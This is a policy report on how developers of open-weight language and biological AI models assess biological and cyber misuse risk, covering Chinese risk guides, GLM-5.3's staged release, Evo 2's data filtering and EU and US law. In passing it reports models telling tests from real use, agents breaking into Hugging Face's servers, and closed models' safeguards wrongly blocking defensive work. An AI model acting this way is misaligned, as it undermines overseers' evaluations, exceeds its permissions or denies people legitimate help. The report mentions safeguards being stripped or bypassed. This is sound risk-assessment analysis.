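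- *Enabling capability (C)* is what the model can do without safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by retraining it.
- *Societal resilience (R)* is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. In this example, it would depend partly on how quickly hospitals repair their software.

Assessors also have to consider the types of attacker together, because a professional team can remove the model's refusals and upload the modified version, which an ordinary user can then obtain without any skill.

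A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb, so a capability that is acceptable in a well-defended society could be unacceptable in a vulnerable one. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply to a model that people in any country can download. A model that Shanghai's largest hospitals could cope with might do serious damage at a rural clinic abroad, and Concordia AI and Z.ai do not say whose resilience should count. They also ask for a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions rather than giving a formula for combining them, and a company without specialists would struggle to make that judgment.

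### The tests before release, and who should run them

The advice on testing is that, before training, the company should choose its data carefully and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Before release, it should simulate attacks on the weights, including retraining the model, editing the weights directly, merging the model with another, and compressing it.

The company should also compare the model with existing tools and closed models to estimate its marginal risk. It should retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. Concordia AI and Z.ai note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

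Developers are responsible for most of the assessment work. Concordia AI and Z.ai want auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal workings, but they do not name anyone who could do the audit. They reserve the most intensive testing, including a third-party audit, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Open models that match the best closed ones need standardised tests, and those well below that level need only simplified tests.

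This scale is lenient towards developers that follow a few months behind. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models in hacking, so the scale would not have required an outside audit of it. A developer could stay in the groups with lighter requirements indefinitely while its models became much more dangerous, as long as closed models stayed ahead. The red lines should prevent this because they do not depend on what competitors have released, but they only help if someone competent checks whether a model has crossed them.

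The company would then place its model in one of three zones.

| Zone | What the developer has found | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, admit only vetted or approved users, or keep the model on its own servers while considering the weights |
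| Red | The model has crossed a red line | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

If the hospital-software model landed in the yellow zone, the company could reduce the risk and evaluate it again.

Few methods of reducing the risk keep working once the weights are public. Concordia AI and Z.ai consider filtering the training data one of the most durable. They are more doubtful about "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, because retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. In a newer approach, developers confine selected abilities to separate parts of the model and withhold those parts at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

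For the last stage, governance, Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest internal audits, a committee for open releases and an emergency plan. They also want sites that host the model and companies that adapt it to set up their own checks. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model and uses it for harm.

### What is binding and what is advice

Concordia AI and Z.ai address their recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not commit in the text to following them. TC260's guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is also voluntary. Its second version, from 2025, gave more attention to the misuse of open models and called for a system of safety assessment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). TC260 published a third version in September 2026.

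Chinese law regulates these companies mostly on matters other than biological and cyber risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the 2023 rules on generative AI services, which apply to both open and closed models and focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A company can therefore have staff who know how to test a model for forbidden political content but no one qualified to judge the model's answers about viruses.

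The government also has reasons to favour open release. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, say that state support played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but is not guaranteed to continue. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the fact that DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released that officials did not consider releasing them an unacceptable risk. This does not show that officials had seen biological or cyber tests.

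### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

Concordia AI and Z.ai use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Wagner works for Z.ai's partner, but a single earlier example would disprove his claim.

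Z.ai also published cyber results for GLM-5.3, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, another such test, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours and 130 within six, while GLM-5.2 solved 29 and 39 in the same times.

The card's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are identical to those in the British and American institutes' joint assessment in July. Z.ai probably copied them from that assessment, which it had not commissioned, to use as a baseline for its own model.

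Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's cyber ability developed faster than it expected, although Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. Anyone who had relied on CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, then about five weeks old, would have badly underestimated the new model. This is a good reason to test again whenever the training changes.

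The base model that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share may be more informative about biology. A model acquires much of its factual knowledge in the first stage of training, so GLM-5.2's score on SecureBio's human-pathogens test is a reasonable first guess for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's card has no biology test to check that guess against, and no safeguards test, tampered-model evaluation or risk zone.

Public accounts of the release do not name the security partners or give their findings. The partners may have assessed how dangerous the model was, or they may have spent most of the two weeks using it to find flaws in their own software, which would help defenders but would not be a domain risk assessment. Anthropic later found that relatively simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

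Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend full publication for models in the green zone and list staged access as a treatment for those in the yellow zone. Z.ai may have decided during the two weeks that GLM-5.3 was green, or it may have released a yellow model. It could not have applied the finished guide, which came out more than two months later, though it may have worked from a draft. Z.ai has not yet published an assessment under the guide with any of its releases. A red rating would now come too late to contain GLM-5.3, because by early September Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions of it.

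### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have said

According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, DeepSeek acknowledged in a 2025 *Nature* paper that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past a model's safeguards, and that retraining can weaken those safeguards further. DeepSeek also claims to have dealt with the problem through a "risk control system". China Media Project took five minutes to get past the safeguards on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running. UK AISI had needed up to seven hours for some of the models it tested, though the two groups probably made different requests.

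Reporting that DeepSeek tests internally for severe risks still relies on one unnamed person. The company did not join the second round of safety commitments by Chinese AI developers, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Signing would not have proved much, because AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that made the international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

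For Moonshot, the best published evidence comes from the British and American institutes. Concordia AI reported in late October 2026 that Kimi was curbing cyber offence, but this safeguard doesn't show that Moonshot had measured the danger first.

Alibaba does not appear to have said anything publicly about testing Qwen for help with biological or cyber attacks. CAICT, an outside body, has rated nine Qwen models, but its ratings do not show what Alibaba did before release. Alibaba can afford specialists, so it has probably chosen either not to run such tests or not to publish the results.

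### Whether testing is keeping up with the frameworks

Chinese developers may be gaining the ability to assess their models through partnerships. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited Z.ai with sharing more about its risk assessments. Within the next year, Z.ai published cyber scores, delayed a release and wrote a risk guide with Concordia AI. ByteDance has set up a safety department, according to Concordia AI.

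A more sceptical reading is that Chinese organisations have produced guidance much faster than test results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought in December that companies' disclosures still fell short, and the following summer they gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment. The published Chinese tests appear to cover models already in use, and CAICT does not name most of the models it tested.

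For cybersecurity, the first reading has become more plausible since August. Z.ai measured a dangerous ability, published the scores and changed its release plan, though its partners' findings remain private. For biology, the sceptical reading fits the evidence better. Shanghai AI Lab's latest evaluation and Z.ai's model card both omit biology. Concordia AI's monitoring is the main exception.

A shortage of specialists may explain some of this, but Z.ai could do better without hiring its own biologists. Concordia AI already runs biology tests on other companies' models, and Shanghai AI Lab has done so in the past. Either could test the next GLM model before Z.ai releases the weights, and Z.ai would not have to send them abroad.

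## How do academic developers of biological models assess misuse risk?

Z.ai and the other companies discussed so far build models that learn mostly from text. Other AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA and RNA sequences or the structures of proteins. A model of DNA learns to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Scientists use such models to estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, or to generate new sequences that they can make and test in a laboratory.

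Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Unlike a language-model company without biologists, these teams understand the data, but they may have nobody who has written a threat model or tried to defeat an AI model's safeguards. Ordinary biological training does not fill this gap, because someone who has spent ten years making enzymes more stable may know little about how pathogens spread or what an attacker would need.

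Biological models also need different tests, because a model that reads and writes only DNA cannot take a written virology test or refuse a request in conversation. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes biological tools as a different "threat surface" from language models. She warns that models which speed up vaccine research could also help someone develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that several tests, including SecureBio's, measure language models' help with biology, while biological models lack even basic measurements.

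### How the Evo 2 team assessed its model

Evo 2 is one of the few biological models whose developers reported both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with Nvidia and several universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the model was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code over several months, using more than 2,000 Nvidia processors. Few university groups could train a model on that scale. In February 2025 the team made the weights, code and training data public.

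Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory helped the Evo 2 team with responsible development and deployment. Another contributor, Jaspreet Pannu, has worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and wrote *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* with Bloomfield and colleagues. Evo 2's developers therefore had the kind of specialist that most academic teams lack. But Hernandez-Boussard and Pannu are both co-authors of the Evo 2 paper, so they did not provide an independent review like METR's for gpt-oss.

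The main precaution was to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 Arc Institute said the team had excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. Its later account, *Evo 2* (March 2026), mentions only viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The two descriptions leave it unclear whether the team also excluded disease-causing bacteria.

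The team then tested how the exclusion affected the finished model. Most language-model developers report less about their filtering. Evo 2 was worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them. In red-team tests, the sequences it generated for the proteins of pathogenic viruses were "effectively random". This weakness also makes Evo 2 less useful to researchers studying human viruses to find treatments.

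These results describe the model as Arc released it. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that people with the weights of open biological models can get past such safeguards, because some of the relevant knowledge persists. Arc's tests are therefore weak evidence about the worst case. Arc says that future models will need further safety work as they become more capable. By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, so a better safeguard could protect only later models.

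Evidence about what Evo 2 can do in practice has also changed since its release. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, from April 2025, noted that nobody had made any of Evo 2's generated genomes in a laboratory and tested them in living cells. It also suggested that many of the published tests might measure how well the model recalled its training data. A year after release, Arc reported that 16 of 285 designs from an adapted version of Evo 2 had worked as bacteriophages. These viruses infect only bacteria and have just 11 genes, so the result does not show that Evo 2 is dangerous. But anyone who had judged the model harmless because its designs were untested would have had to reconsider within about a year.

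*GENERator* (2025) describes another genomic model trained without viral genomes. Its developers used only eukaryotic genomes because they wanted a biologically coherent dataset, and they call adding viruses alongside their hosts a promising next step. GENERator and Evo 2 might do equally badly on a test about human viruses, but only Evo 2's developers have given safety as a reason for leaving those viruses out.

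### How many biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI's survey is the best available overview of the field. Its researchers searched academic databases, got about 34,000 results, and used language models to select relevant papers and extract details from them. They counted a safeguard only if the developers had taken a concrete step to reduce misuse, so a statement that the benefits of release outweigh the risks did not count.

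The survey includes some leading language models, which have far more safeguards than the other models, so the right-hand column below excludes them. The first two figures in that column are approximations calculated from the shares Epoch reports.

| What the developers documented | All 1,196 models, per cent | Without leading language models, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment before release | 2.5 | About 1 |
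| A test for dangerous capabilities | 2.3 | About 0.8 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Roughly a dozen biological models came with a risk assessment, and 17 had a safeguard. For about a third of those 17, such as Evo 2, the safeguard was filtering the training data. For most of the others, it was changes made after training.

The true figures may be somewhat higher. Epoch's staff checked by hand every entry that listed a safeguard, so few of those entries should be wrong, but the language models could have missed some safeguards. Epoch also left out about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually. A laboratory may also have asked a biosecurity colleague for advice without mentioning it in its paper. Safeguards would still be rare unless Epoch had missed dozens of cases. In an earlier survey, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, fewer than 3 per cent of models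 had any.

Most of these models may not need safeguards. Nearly half of those in the newer survey design proteins or small molecules, and a program that predicts how well a painkiller dissolves, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Epoch's percentages do not measure how many of the worrying models have gone unassessed, which is the number that matters.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, rated how easily someone could misuse particular tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* covers 57 state-of-the-art tools and marks 13 as Red, meaning high concern. Several of these can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 are Amber, meaning each case needs a closer look.

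RAND and CLTR flagged 28 of the 57 biological tools in their sample, while Epoch found only 17 biological models with safeguards in a sample about twenty times as large. The researchers chose their samples differently. RAND and CLTR picked advanced tools, so their results don't show what share of all biological models is dangerous, and Epoch covered only recent releases. Even so, some tools that needed a safeguard probably lacked one.

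### What help academic teams can get

RAND is now turning the index into an observatory that will track new tools. It also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it. The calculator would then estimate the risk and suggest suitable safeguards. This could help a laboratory that has good biologists but no biosecurity staff, although the estimate would depend on how well the team understood its own model. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

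*AI and biosecurity* (2024) describes a voluntary statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, in which some developers committed to developing tests for dangerous capabilities and running them before release. Epoch's survey covers the period since then, and only about nine of its biological models came with such a test. This does not prove that signatories broke their commitment, because most of the developers in the survey may never have signed.

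A team worried about a model can use managed access, which means letting only approved people use it. The simplest way is to keep the model on the team's own servers and let outsiders send it requests, but Epoch found that only 3.8 per cent of models were available solely through a programming interface. Keeping the weights private is much more common, since developers released them for only about 23 per cent of models. But 46 per cent came with training data and 28 per cent with training code. If a team has published both, withholding the weights may achieve little, because most of these models are small enough for another group to retrain.

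Some researchers arrange access to their code and data case by case. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which builds on Evo 2, keeps its code and data private for biosecurity reasons. It offers access to "appropriate individuals" after a review, but does not name a reviewer or define who is appropriate.

Suppose a virologist in Nairobi asks a laboratory in Toronto for its model. Someone at the laboratory has to confirm who she is, decide whether her project is legitimate and find out who else in her group will have the files. A doctoral student might do this well for three requests a year but not for three hundred, and someone else will have to take over when the student graduates. If the laboratory approves only people it knows, it will favour well-connected universities and may still not stop a determined attacker.

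Large companies also find it difficult to control access. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic added that state actors of concern "routinely evade" its access controls. A university that screens users with a request form would probably do no better. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that AI agents could reproduce what a restricted biological tool does or get around its safeguards.

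Funders and journals could require an assessment, and academics depend on both in a way that companies do not. Funders are better placed to require one because they can set conditions before training begins, when the team can still change the data. A journal usually receives a paper after the laboratory has trained the model, and sometimes after it has published the weights. Evo 2's weights had been public for about a year when *Nature* published the paper, so a referee who objected to open release could not have reversed it. Epoch's database records what developers did but not whether a funder or journal had asked for it, so its low figures could mean that few funders and journals set such conditions or that laboratories do not meet them.

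### Whether assessment would slow useful science

A university researcher could fairly object that all this would delay good work and prevent very little harm. The open release of Evo 2 made it much easier for other groups to use the model in their own research. They have already used it to study genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's disease and to sort mutations in farm animals. One group made a compact version for studying how genomes fold, which cuts the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500.

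Turning a computer design into a weapon is difficult. Of Arc's 285 phage designs, 269 failed, even though experts produced and tested them. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of advanced AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, so a model on its own may be the wrong thing to control.

Richard Moulange of CLTR expects people to put their biology questions to AI agents, which will run a range of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. If he is right, a laboratory can no longer assume that only experts can use its model. Transformer adds that most biological design tools are open-source and lack guardrails. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and other universities told their colleagues that other parts of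 the life sciences would not tolerate releasing new models without basic safety checks.

The objection is a strong argument against fully assessing every model, but a much weaker one against a short check to identify the few that need a full assessment. Such a check might take a laboratory an afternoon. The greater burden comes later, if a team decides to exclude data or restrict access, and it falls on a small part of the field. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch could identify, only 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Starting with models like those would not affect most protein and drug designers. But it would slow some of the people working on vaccines and new variants, and delays in their work could lead to deaths.

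## Which developers should have to assess these risks, and which must by law?

Small language-model companies, like university laboratories, can object to the cost of assessment. They also have an extra argument, because another developer usually offers a stronger model already. The laws passed so far exempt most of these companies, but they base the exemptions on computing power and revenue, which are only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

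### The case for exempting developers behind the leaders

The main reason to exempt these developers is that their models add little risk. If a criminal can already use a better model, a weaker one helps him little, and tests of the better model give a rough upper limit on what the weaker one can do. Assessment also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue, since a laboratory trial costs about the same for any company. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which METR put at $1.9 million, would take 1.8 per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but less than 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company that took in $500 million.

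If the burden is too heavy, small developers may stop publishing weights, and the public would lose the benefits of open models. Companies described those benefits in an open letter on 24 July 2026. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text. Mistral and Reflection AI signed it.

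The signatories cite wider access and control over data as benefits of open-weight models. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede "real and distinct risks" but think prohibition is the wrong response.

Requiring an assessment is much milder than prohibition. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation and ask policymakers to invest in shared evaluation frameworks. But they also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with testing a model before release, before anyone has had a chance to do harm with it. If a government waited for an attack before requiring tests, the tests would come too late for the model involved.

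The best evidence for the signatories' view comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. It then turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

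Hugging Face's experience is a good reason to publish capable models, but it doesn't justify releasing them without testing. The drawback of testing first is that it delays access for defenders as well as attackers.

### What the marginal-risk argument leaves out

Developers who appeal to marginal risk often compare their open model with the best closed one, which has safeguards. Anthropic could ban the accounts it suspected of biological misuse because Claude runs on systems Anthropic oversees. Nobody can ban the users of a downloaded copy in this way. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual term for versions with their refusals removed.

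An open model that is six months behind the leaders may therefore be the first to offer its level of ability without anyone watching. GLM-5.3 shows how much depends on the comparison. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks. That is about 22 points below the average of the leading American models in July, which suggests a small marginal risk. It is also 22 points above Kimi K3, the best open model in that July assessment, which suggests a large one. (Z.ai ran its own test of GLM-5.3, so both gaps are approximate.)

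Whether a new open model should be compared with closed models or with the best existing open model depends on the attacker. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards. People with that skill can already use much of what closed models can do, so an open model with similar capabilities adds less for them. Novices are more likely to be limited to the best open model. Biological threat models are mostly about novices, so the argument for exemption is weaker in biology than in hacking.

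Closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the top open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for two earlier models. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability had averaged only four months since January.

Half a year gives defenders time to repair some software, but a model that arrives that late can still be dangerous, because an attacker only needs one that is good enough for the target. Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

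Another difficulty is that the baseline rises as more capable models are released. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard keeps changing and that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. They want shared standards that place stricter conditions on more advanced models, perhaps with some weights available only to verified users. A regulator could also fix the baseline at a particular date, so that small increases in risk would be visible as they added up.

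These objections count against a general exemption for developers behind the leaders, but they don't mean that every developer needs a study like OpenAI's. A fairer rule would excuse a developer from further work once it had shown that its model, with refusals removed, falls well short of existing open models in the relevant field. This should apply only if those existing models are not themselves alarming, since a model could fall well short of alarming ones and still be dangerous. Ai2 could probably show this for hacking with a few days of public tests, but even a small company could not if its model were about to become the best open one in that field.

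### How much testing a regulator can reasonably demand

In Europe this is partly a legal question, because EU law requires public measures to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) applies that principle to AI testing. The article grew out of workshops held by the EU's AI Office, where Mougan and several co-authors work. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the article is a guide to how regulators may think, not official policy.

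A requirement to run a particular test has to pass three steps:

- *Suitability.* The test must provide a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- *Necessity.* No other test may provide at least as much information for a lower burden. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as interference with the company's business.
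- *Balancing.* The burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information, given how risky the model seems and what the developer can afford.

Suppose a company with 30 employees and no security specialist wants to publish the weights of a programming model. A regulator is considering whether to make the company run CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software.

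CyberGym is probably suitable, because the regulator's main worry is that someone will use the model to find unknown flaws in public code. But if the model scored close to the maximum, the test would not be sensitive enough. Mougan and colleagues also hold that a test must account for how people will access the model, which is a good reason to test a version without refusals when the weights are open.

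The necessity step requires comparing a test with cheaper ones. Mougan and colleagues compare CyberGym with HonestCyberEval and BountyBench. HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, which makes the task much easier. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but running it requires setting up several systems. CyberGym covers more flaws than either and seems to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three can pass the necessity step, because each can provide a level of information that the others can't provide at lower cost.

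But the company may not need to run all of CyberGym. If the model solves 20 per cent of the tasks and the tasks are independent, the standard error of its score on n tasks is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n). That is four percentage points for 100 tasks and two for 400, so the company would pay for four times as much computing to halve the uncertainty. If the regulator only needs to know whether the true score is nearer 20 or 50 per cent, 100 tasks are enough.

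For the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test and continuing only if the result is worrying or unclear. The company would run HonestCyberEval first. If the model can't exploit a flaw even when shown where it is, it is unlikely to find one alone, and requiring CyberGym as well would be excessive. Success would be only weak evidence of danger because the task is easy, but the company would then have to run a harder test.

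Being small reduces what a developer has to do, but only up to a point. Mougan and colleagues would make the burden depend on a developer's size and capacity, but also on how it plans to release the model and how far its constraints are its own doing. A company as rich as Alibaba could hardly use a lack of biologists as an excuse, and a start-up that left two days for testing could not use a lack of time. Open release can also be an early sign of higher risk, which justifies more testing.

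This approach would save small developers less in biology. The cheapest biology test, the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP, clears very few models because nearly all capable models do well on it. Most developers would soon need to run tests that require specialists, or show that their model scores lower than other open models on harder questions.

Regulators will also need their own specialists. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure how much information a test provides or to weigh that information against the burden. Until there is one, someone has to judge each case.

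### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act can require a company with very little revenue to test its models for severe risks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can dispute this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. According to Mougan and colleagues, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

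The Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, so developers of those models must carry out the evaluations in Article 55 even if the models are open. Some other open-weight models may not qualify either, because a licence that restricts use by high-revenue companies, such as Mistral's for Medium 3.5, is probably not open enough.

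The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in more detail how developers can comply. It is voluntary, and Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral reportedly committed to it. The risks that signatories must always assess include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as offensive hacking. The Code also calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the field, which smaller developers lack.

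Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions that are important to such developers. The first applies when the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model whose risk is already acceptable. This is a stricter version of the marginal-risk argument, because it isn't enough that a rival has released a similar model. The second applies when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. This exception is realistic given the shortage of specialists, but it means that a model could be released without an outside test.

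The Act also calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply, and the Code lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the AI Office for help. Small firms must still evaluate a model that poses a systemic risk.

### What the American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

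| Law | When it applies | Training compute | Who must report on severe-risk assessments | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 | Above 10^25 operations | Any developer above the line, whatever its revenue | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Above 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No compulsory audit |
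| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Above 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Annual independent audit |

Lawyers disagree about whether New York's law includes a cost test. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an additional requirement that the computing for a model cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that this test was in the original law and that the final version follows California's definition. MultiState is probably right, since it traces the change and Davis Wright Tremaine also describes the amended law without a cost test. A cost test could have exempted a developer that trained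 a very large model for $100 million or less.

According to MultiState, the amended New York law exempts academic research, and legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits that appeared in earlier drafts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

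Few developers of any kind will have to comply soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models. That would include Chinese companies, although a state might struggle to collect a penalty from one with no American office.

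### When a model crosses the European line

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training compute. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

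Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, and assume that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 8.8 × 10^24

This is just under the EU's threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, the result would be about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The model would cross the EU's threshold at about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 340 trillion.

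The formula leaves out later training, such as practice on programming tasks. If that training added 14 per cent to the computing used, the model with 30 trillion tokens would cross the European line too. Developers can also reach the line by using more training data, without making their models larger. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025.

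A developer just over the line would have to evaluate its model for systemic risks, while one just under it would not, unless the Commission designated its model. But the extra ten trillion tokens might be mostly web pages about cooking and football. Removing virology papers from the original 30 trillion would probably reduce biological risk more than leaving out the extra ten trillion, yet it would hardly change the amount of compute. Compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, but it is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, because an engineer can check it before training starts, without a biologist.

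### What Illinois would require of Z.ai

Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger. Z.ai's GLM models have led open-weight models in hacking, yet its 2025 revenue of $105 million is about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in Illinois' law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Z.ai would not be a "large frontier developer" unless its affiliates took in another $395 million. Alibaba and Xiaomi would easily exceed the revenue threshold, so they would qualify if they trained a model with enough computing.

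If Z.ai trained a model with less than 10^26 operations, it would have no duties for that model under the Act. If it used more, it would be an ordinary "frontier developer" and would have to publish a report listing its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Z.ai could comply in full without testing the model on biology or hacking.

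Z.ai would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The rule on false statements could give a cautious company a small reason to publish nothing, although the Act protects statements made reasonably and in good faith.

A company above the revenue threshold would have to do much more. From 2028, it must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. Publishing weights counts as a release because the Act defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying".

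The Act's definition of catastrophic risk limits what these assessments must cover. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon qualifies. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so the definition might not cover a model that helps a criminal find flaws while he directs the attack. The law probably doesn't cover biological models such as Evo 2 at all, because it applies only to models designed for general use.

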